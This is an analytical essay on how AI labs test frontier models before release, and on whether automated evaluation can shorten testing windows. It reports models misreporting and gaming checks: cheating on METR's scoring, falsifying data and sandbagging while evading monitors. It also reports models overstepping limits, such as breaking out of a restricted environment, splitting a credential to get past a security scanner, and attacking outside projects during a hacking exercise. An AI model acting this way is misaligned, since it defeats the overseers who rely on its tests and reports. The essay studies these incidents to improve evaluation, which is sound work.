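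Anthropic researchers built three AI agents to audit models because human audits "take time and are hard to validate", according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The first agent investigated models for hidden goals, the second wrote evaluations, and the third held hundreds of probing conversations at once. The researchers judged that 88% of the second agent's evaluations measured what they were supposed to. They also deliberately gave test models ten unusual behaviours, and the third agent found seven of them.

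The second result is especially useful because the researchers knew what was there to find, so they could count what the agent missed. OpenAI's framework has no comparable figure. But ten behaviours are too few for a precise estimate, and finding seven of them is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The method also works better for behaviour than for dangerous abilities. Researchers can easily make a model flatter its users, but giving a model the ability to design a virus, to see whether a test detects it, would create the danger they want to avoid.

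In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool based on this work. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model plays the user, simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

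Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives a before-and-after comparison, which OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times did not. Researchers had spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. A few months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. Some of the saving must have come from already knowing what they wanted to measure, but it is large enough that experience alone probably doesn't explain it. The comparison covers only the time needed to build one test, which is part of the work of deciding whether to release a model.

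Petri would also make it easy to run the kind of test that OpenAI lacked for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In one of the 111 situations that came with the tool, the auditor pretends to be a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. A test like this might well have caught the update's tendency to endorse delusions. But Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch, so Petri saves time mostly after a person has thought of a situation to test.

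The judges have to be reliable, because people can't read everything Petri produces. In Anthropic's pilot, each of 14 models took part in 555 conversations, and five judge models scored every one. GPT-5 seemed to score some OpenAI models more leniently than the other judges did, and o4-mini systematically underrated worrying transcripts. A company that relied on a single judge, particularly one from its own model family, could easily get overly reassuring results. Anthropic recommended reading a representative sample by hand and wrote that Petri "is not a substitute for careful human review".

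### How well the automated tests worked

In December 2025, Anthropic released a companion tool called Bloom, which measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that they designed, refined and generated tests for four behaviours across 16 models in only a few days. One of the four was sycophancy towards users with delusions.

They checked the tool in two ways:

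- They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that it put the transcripts in exactly the same order. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75.
- They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and tested whether Bloom could tell them apart from the ordinary versions. It could for nine. The tenth behaviour was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

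These results are encouraging, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by looking at Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped Claude score well.

The researchers found a more serious weakness in a further experiment: the results could change greatly depending on which model conducted the conversations. For one odd behaviour, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the tester, but by about six with other testers. The behaviour was just as strong in each case, but GPT-5 was bad at bringing it out. A weak automated tester can therefore make a model look safe, just as a poor prompt or a broken tool can.

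Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Petri's simulated users were often easy to tell from real ones, for instance because they used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages cut signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. That is good progress, but about half of the problem remains, and the figure covers only cases where the model put its suspicion into words. Some models also began to overlook planted opportunities for misbehaviour because the testers had hidden them better, so a lower misbehaviour score could mean only that the model hadn't noticed the opportunity.

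### Time pressure at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company recognised that a model with bad goals could use this role to influence how its own abilities were measured. It also warned that with development schedules still compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

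OpenAI had presented automation as a reason it needed less time for testing, whereas Anthropic said its staff had relied on automation partly because they were short of time, and it treated the result as a risk.

Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second argument is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence presumably came through software that the model had helped to fix. The argument still has some value because Anthropic also studied the model's internal workings and had outside groups test it. The company could have strengthened it by having people review every change to the scoring code, or by rerunning a few important tests on software that Opus 4.6 had not changed.

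A model could also damage a test by accident. A mistake in a hurried fix could make scores too low, and people might not notice if the scores looked plausible. Anthropic's corrections to the card illustrate how such errors can go unnoticed. After publication, a better program for detecting cheating on web-search tests found 11 improper solutions in one set of results that the original program had missed. Correcting them lowered the score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the test had little to do with catastrophic risk, but the original program had seemed to work until the better one contradicted it.

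Many of Anthropic's fixed tests were also too easy for Opus 4.6. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, it solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Anthropic wrote that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress or give useful signals about future models. Running them faster would not fix this. Anthropic did at least start replacing them, since its card for the later Opus 4.8 included some cyber benchmarks that earlier cards had not.

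The same thing happened with tests of AI research. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule this out. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with the tools available then or soon. Some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools, and an experimental scaffold more than doubled its performance on one automated test.

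For biological weapons, Anthropic relied partly on a trial with expert participants. The experts' plans still contained errors that would have made the plans fail, and Opus 4.6 helped them slightly less than its predecessor had. Anthropic acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about its conclusion. The release decision therefore depended more on people as the automated tests became less informative.

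Anthropic used automation well in one respect. It tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safeguards, and counted the best score from any of them in its final assessment. Anthropic used these checkpoints much more cautiously than OpenAI used o1's.

### The critics, and a 24-hour review

Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI for short testing periods and later made the same complaint about Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he wrote that the company was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days, which was "not enough time". He also objected that most of the model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He expected he would have been fine with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, but he wasn't entirely sure.

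His description may be right about the volume of testing, but it is less fair to the evidence behind the most important decisions. People took part in the biological trial and the staff survey, and government testers and Apollo Research also examined the model. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted, had a narrower worry, that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, he also found the company's reasons for ruling out the next risk level flimsy. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, credits Anthropic with being more transparent than any other frontier developer but argues that it acknowledged the problem of self-evaluation without resolving it. That seems right, since Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards but didn't describe the safeguards in that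 part of the card.

Anthropic gave its alignment researchers and their colleagues 24 hours to test its next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, before letting staff use it widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic later admitted the most worrying behaviours appeared only after that test, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked systems had been hard to test properly in so little time.

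This is one of the few cases in which people kept monitoring a model after a short review and then published what the review had missed. It is fairly strong evidence that a day of testing isn't enough for a model that can act on its own for long periods, even at a company with some of the best automated tools. It doesn't show that Anthropic tested too briefly before public release, because the 24 hours applied only to internal use and the company kept monitoring after that. Checking a model before staff get it is also close to what METR had recommended a year earlier.

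### Meta's product reviews

Meta had the most ambitious plans to replace people. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, published by the American public radio network NPR, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, citing internal company documents. For years, human reviewers had done almost all of this work, checking whether new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content.

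Under the new system, a product team would fill out a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would identify risks and list requirements the team had to meet before launch. According to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*, the documents covered sensitive areas including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta replied that it wanted to streamline decisions and was automating only "low-risk decisions", while people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reported that products in the EU would keep a separate review process, and quoted Meta as saying it was seeing language models perform "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas".

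The 90% figure and the promise to automate only low-risk decisions can both be true, since most changes to an app are probably minor. It is harder to identify the ones that aren't. The product team fills in the questionnaire, and it wants to launch. It may also leave out a danger because it hasn't thought of it, and an AI reviewer that sees only the answers has little chance of noticing the omission. A human reviewer could miss the same danger, but could also ask a question that wasn't on the form.

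A former Meta executive warned that the company was "creating higher risks", according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. Another person interviewed by NPR was more sympathetic, arguing that companies that want both speed and quality will have to use more AI, "because humans can only do so much in a period of time", but that people should still provide checks and balances. Meta could have tested these views by having its previous human reviewers check a random sample of the automated approvals and publishing how often they disagreed.

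Meta's plan covers reviews of product features, not tests of new frontier models for biological or cyber risks. In a feature review, a company considers what might go wrong when it changes a product it largely understands. Testing a frontier model also involves finding out what the model can do, and a questionnaire filled in by the model's developers can't reveal an ability they haven't discovered. The plan is evidence that a large developer was willing to let AI make routine safety decisions, but it is not a second example of OpenAI's claim.

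### Which claims each company made

None of the three companies argued, as OpenAI had, that automation helped to justify a shorter period of testing for a new frontier model. Each of the separate claims does appear in some form, though often about different work:

| Company | The same work takes less time | Software can replace human probing | The time allowed was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not claimed in its public defence | Not claimed; it described red-teaming by people | It called its checks "rigorous" but gave no length |
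| Anthropic, on Claude models | Yes, for building behavioural tests and sorting transcripts, with some measurements | No; it recommended careful human review | It judged Opus 4.6 fit for release, but warned about time pressure and uncertain conclusions |
| Meta, on product features | Yes, with "instant" decisions | Yes, for reviews it considered low-risk | Not claimed for testing frontier models |

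## Testing windows at OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

If automation made long testing windows unnecessary, outside testers should have been able to reach firm conclusions about OpenAI's later releases quickly, and the company should have needed less human probing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These releases came four to 17 months after the company's reply to the Financial Times, which gave its automated testing time to improve.

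### Hours, days and computing time

Four months after its reply, OpenAI clearly still relied heavily on human testers for GPT-5. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's red team and outside groups had tested the model for weeks, and it quoted the system card's total of more than 9,000 hours across all red-teaming campaigns. SC Media attributed a lower figure, about 5,000 hours, to an OpenAI spokesperson. The two figures may cover different campaigns. Both are several times the thousand hours that OpenAI reported for o3, though the o3 hours covered only biological risks.

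According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the US government requested this and that OpenAI planned a general release in the following weeks. METR published its evaluation on the day the preview began. METR (2026) doesn't say how long it had to test the model, but it lists what OpenAI provided: the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. That guide should have prevented the trouble METR had with o1's tools.

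According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days to test the model, and on two of those days had fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute had "a limited amount of testing time". Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks, using both people and software.

| Model | Outside testers' access | Human red-teaming | Automated work |
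|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Weeks of testing by OpenAI and outside groups | More than 9,000 hours, or about 5,000 according to a spokesperson | Included a jailbreak benchmark and AI review of the model's reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR: not stated | Not stated in METR's report | Included METR's set of software tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo: three days; UK institute: "limited"; others: not stated | Hours not stated; four private organisations took part | Most tests of ability and alignment, plus at least 200,000 GPU-hours of jailbreak testing |

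The 200,000 hours are computing time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, and OpenAI describes them as only part of the total. A thousand such chips would complete them in a little over eight days. Human testers can't be added on that scale, so this is good evidence that automation saves time on some work. OpenAI's automated searches also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, whereas the four private organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

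This is some of the best evidence that software can do the work of human attackers, at least for jailbreaks. But the comparison is unfair, because OpenAI's internal red-teaming could often draw on Astra's reasoning and the company's confidential safeguard policies, while the outside groups mainly got feedback on which safeguard had blocked them. The outside groups may also have tested a version that OpenAI had already repaired.

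### What testers could conclude about Astra

Apollo ran some tests thousands of times in its three days. In one, Astra worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models and could falsify data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt included an explanation of how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing. When Apollo tested o3 the year before, it could run some tests only once.

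But Apollo didn't think the low rates were substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It cited the short testing window and said Astra often noted in its reasoning that it was being tested. More runs would make the 0.17% figure more precise, but Astra would still often suspect a test, and Apollo wanted to know how it behaves when it doesn't.

The UK institute measured several abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it was less sure whether Astra could evade monitoring in practice.

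It also left open whether Astra would attack real projects. In a simulated hacking exercise, the institute gave Astra a very difficult challenge and made it look as though someone had accidentally left the internet connected. Astra sometimes attacked what looked like open-source projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities and trying to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the result is much less worrying if it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card and began releasing the model.

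When the institute tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, its experts needed only six hours of red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that the institute couldn't verify the final configuration.

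### One model, three measurements

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a fast automated test may settle little. As with o3, METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

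| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given in the summary |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40% of the time, and its time horizon is less than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is much longer than a day. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves four successes in six, or 67%. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

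None of the scoring rules is obviously right, and METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. With the cheating discarded, the upper end of Sol's interval was almost 900 times the lower end. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller step up from GPT-5, the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on benchmark results OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and o3 had done better than METR expected from an earlier trend. Readers also have to trust OpenAI's own benchmarks. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions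 that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Scoring rules made a similar difference to one of Astra's biology tests, where someone had to decide how to count refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, well below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI sensibly used the higher figure and treated Astra as High in biology. It also published the thresholds for these tests, so readers can see how close each result was.

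### When models notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was common in Astra. Anthropic had tried to reduce this behavior with Petri 2.0. When Astra was set to reason at great length, Apollo found remarks about being tested in the reasoning of 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%.

OpenAI tried to find out whether Astra's awareness of possible tests had changed its behaviour. The company took about 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra would have handled them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than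 Sol.

That check makes the improvement more believable, but it misses suspicions the model doesn't write down. Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol and can do more without writing any. The UK institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol, though some of Astra's success may have come from having seen the problems before.

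OpenAI also instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, and its accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69%. When Astra was told to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret.

None of this shows that Astra did so in its real tests. The model was following instructions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. But in June, METR wrote that it would be worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI was evidently able to detect it. Astra misbehaved much less in tests and was better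 at evading monitors. It may simply be better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but the available tests can't rule out that it learned to avoid detection.

### What people found in the transcripts

Reading transcripts helped OpenAI find faults in its tests. In one biology test, models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one was correct. From the transcripts, OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". OpenAI decided to retire the test partly for this reason.

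In another test, Astra seemed slightly better than Sol at revealing its actions in its reasoning. OpenAI reviewed the runs by hand and found that most of the apparent misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for instance over which file operation needed the user's permission. The models' reasoning hadn't left out their actions, and the difference in scores meant little.

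Experts also corrected a result that overstated what Astra had shown it could do. OpenAI had Astra search for unknown flaws in a widely used browser without human help, and after 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

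Those 41 hours also suggest a limit to how much time automation can save. Older hacking puzzles were quick, and a developer could run hundreds at once. But a test of what a model can do alone over a day or two takes that long to run, however many chips the developer has. If the result exposes a flaw in the set-up, the tester has to start again, and Apollo's three days would not leave time for many attempts.

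Software can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI decided that the public grader for another hacking benchmark didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had a second AI agent check the cause in each attempt. OpenAI could reuse that agent on every later run, but it first had to notice that the original grader was inadequate.

### Evaluators who couldn't keep up

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the problem affected more than one release. Some testers said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single rate-limited connection to the model, and couldn't run large evaluations in the time they had.

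The testers were anonymous, and the article doesn't tie the shorter windows to a named developer, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular. A few weeks later, Apollo had three days with Astra, a documented example of what the testers described. The complaint about query caps is especially relevant to OpenAI's argument for automation, because faster test software doesn't help an outside tester who has used up the day's queries. The developer can fix this fairly easily, as OpenAI did for Apollo on two of the three days.

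Other delays, such as the time needed to build new tests, are harder to remove. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. As models outgrow existing tests, evaluators need to do more of this slow, expensive work before they have tests worth automating.

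Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily: "You have to stay on their good side." That gives testers a reason not to complain publicly, so they probably run out of time more often than the published record shows.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, shared METR's view that harm can begin before public release, during training or internal tests. The week before the article was published, news emerged that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a safety evaluation. A longer testing window would not have prevented the break-in, and more testing can create more opportunities for harm if containment is poor.

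### What OpenAI's tests missed before internal use

On 20 July, OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company had let some staff use the model under monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this use had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

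In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the competition's instructions asked for results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a flaw in the restricted environment meant to contain it, then posted its results publicly.

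In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces that were rejoined when the program ran, and openly explained that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

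The episode supports OpenAI's case for gradual release, since monitoring caught the problems while only some staff had the model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short round of automated tests is enough. OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour. Its new tests cover longer tasks, as the earlier ones could have, but people learned what to test for by watching the model at work. Internal use served as a longer, more realistic test, much as monitored use of Claude Mythos Preview had at Anthropic.

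### Whether tests could stop a release

OpenAI slowed down in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it tightened controls on training and testing. When it found that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it encrypted the model's checkpoints and began monitoring all work in which Astra used tools. It paused any work that didn't yet meet the new rules, and introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the public release began with a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days.

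So OpenAI can change its plans in response to test results, and Astra's came from both software and people. Astra got full marks on one automated hacking benchmark even at the lowest setting tested, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws in training. The browser attack and a similar one on an operating system were much closer to the attacks on well-protected real systems that the Critical threshold covers. Astra did the hacking alone, while experts supervised it and checked the results but were forbidden to offer ideas.

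The case for rating Astra Critical would have looked weaker based on outside testing alone. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and many hours per target. The difference in results may be due as much to the targets as to the effort, but it is a good reason not to treat a quick negative result as final.

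In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of OpenAI's testing stopping a release, and it counts against the view that the company always puts its launch dates first. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time over what its agents had done that summer, so it might not make the same choice under less scrutiny.

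"Internal tests" could mean automated evaluations, staff reading transcripts or monitored use inside the company. Catching the fault in a quick automated run would be a success for OpenAI's approach, but if staff noticed it over weeks of use, the case would be more like that of the long-running model in July.

The result came soon after OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The name GPT-6.1 suggests a modest update, which a developer might be tempted to clear based on its predecessor's results. METR did something similar with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, relying partly on its GPT-5 evaluation after checking that nothing critical to the risk had changed. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the earlier model's good results would have been a poor guide.

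## Proposals for a minimum testing period

OpenAI decided how long Apollo could test Astra, as developers had in the earlier cases. In a post on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Steven Adler proposed limiting developers' control over testing time with a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. He summed up his reason as "When rushing wins, we all lose."

### Why a common floor might work

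Adler explained the idea a few weeks later in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. He said that a company that tests carefully can lose ground to one that rushes, and that the fear that rivals are rushing is enough to make it hurry. He had seen something similar at OpenAI. When another developer allowed a use of its model without some guardrail, that was treated as a reason for OpenAI to allow it too, because one more company doing so seemed to add little risk.

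A hypothetical example shows how a minimum testing period could help. Two companies have similar models and can test for either two weeks or eight. If they test for the same length of time, each gets half the customers. If one tests for two weeks and the other for eight, the faster company gets 70%. Each company therefore gets more customers by testing for two weeks, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer to test for eight weeks and split the market. A rule requiring eight weeks would let them do that without either losing customers to a faster competitor.

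Adler wanted the minimum to cover more than time, and mentioned the number of people, the amount of compute, the threats companies test for and how they test for them. He called the idea "far from a panacea" and said a lot remained to be worked out. In the interview, he didn't settle how long the period should last, exactly which models it should cover or when it should start.

The effect of a minimum testing period would depend largely on which models it covered and when it began. A rule for "frontier" models would not have covered GPT-4.1 if OpenAI could define "frontier" itself. With o1-preview, OpenAI would have met a two-week minimum if the period had started when METR received the first version of the model, but not if it had restarted when METR received the final one.

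Starting the minimum testing period when testers receive the first version encourages developers to share models early, but most of the period could be spent on a checkpoint that can't operate its tools. Restarting the period for every new version would prevent this, but it would delay a developer's release whenever they fixed a problem that testers found. A long period from first access, with a shorter one for the final version, would probably work better than either.

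A minimum testing period that ends at public release does not address risks inside the company, which were METR's reason for recommending earlier testing. METR also wanted developers to avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle.

### Competition and liability as alternatives

Anthropic has promoted a "race to the top", in which a developer makes safety a selling point and so pushes its rivals to improve. Adler responded in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, published two weeks after his first post. He agreed that competition helps when customers dislike a fault, and cited a chief executive who promised urgent fixes on a Sunday. But he argued that competition doesn't get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own.

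Competition is especially unlikely to lengthen testing for catastrophic risks. Customers notice when a chatbot flatters them, but they can't tell whether experts spent three days or three months checking its knowledge of viruses.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made a similar case for state regulation in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He argued that a race to market punishes companies "for being reasonable" and cited New York's minimum standards for cybersecurity as a precedent.

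Adler also discussed liability as an alternative to a fixed period. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required companies training the most expensive models to write a safety plan. A company could have been liable if its model caused a catastrophe and the company had acted unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its plan. OpenAI opposed the bill, which disappointed Adler.

Liability has the advantage of letting a company spend a week testing a minor update and six months testing a strange new model. But a court would judge the company's testing only after harm had occurred, and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. A company might also underestimate a risk it has never seen. For catastrophic risks, I think liability works better as a supplement to required testing than as a replacement.

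### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU came closest to adopting a minimum testing period. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act, possibly by more burdensome means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

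The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission (2025) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

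Under the Code, adequate evaluation time appears to be at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, though this figure is an example and not a fixed minimum. Apollo's three days with Astra would fall far short of that, although OpenAI's own staff had longer.

The Code also describes how developers can show that an evaluation is trustworthy, for example by using large enough samples, rerunning tests with different prompts and safeguards, and closely inspecting what the model did. Software greatly reduces the work of rerunning tests but helps less with the inspection.

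Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they are exempt only if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar in safety to one already shown to comply. Industry resisted such demands while the Code was in draft, arguing in part that giving outsiders enough time, engineering help, compute and broad access went far beyond existing norms, and that the Code should leave more room for outside research after release.

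### Minor updates and new kinds of model

Any fixed testing period will be too long for some models and too short for others. A month of tests would waste experts' time on a model that differs from its predecessor only in writing style, but might be too little for a model that works alone for days.

The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is a serious attempt to deal with the first half of this problem. The developer compares the new model with an older reference model, one risk at a time, and has to establish three things:

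- It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

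This makes quick automated tests useful for helping developers decide whether a model needs the slower work. The developer must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. This is similar to the buffer Zach Stein-Perlman wanted OpenAI to add to its scores, but neither the Code nor OpenAI's framework specifies how wide it should be.

The benchmarks are still a weak safeguard against changes in behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, and a model can develop that fault without getting any better at hacking or biology. The developer would fail the third condition only if it noticed the fault some other way.

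A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. o3 meets the date requirement, so OpenAI could in principle compare a later model with o3, whose biological abilities it had described as "on the cusp" of High. A short assessment of o3 could then help justify a short assessment of the later model.

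### How findings grow with time

To choose a sensible minimum, regulators would need to know how much testers find in later weeks or months that they missed earlier. There is little evidence on this. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, whereas one GPT-4 tester recalled dangerous capabilities that emerged only after two months. The first result concerns a weakness in safeguards and the second concerns what a model can do, so they can't be combined to estimate how findings increase with testing time.

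A simple model shows what such a curve might look like. Suppose a flaw takes one expert 40 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. An expert who works three eight-hour days finds it about 45% of the time (1 − e^(−24/40) ≈ 0.45). Two experts working separately for three days find it 70% of the time, and one expert with 20 working days finds it 98% of the time. But if the flaw takes 400 hours on average, the expert with 20 days finds it only about a third of the time.

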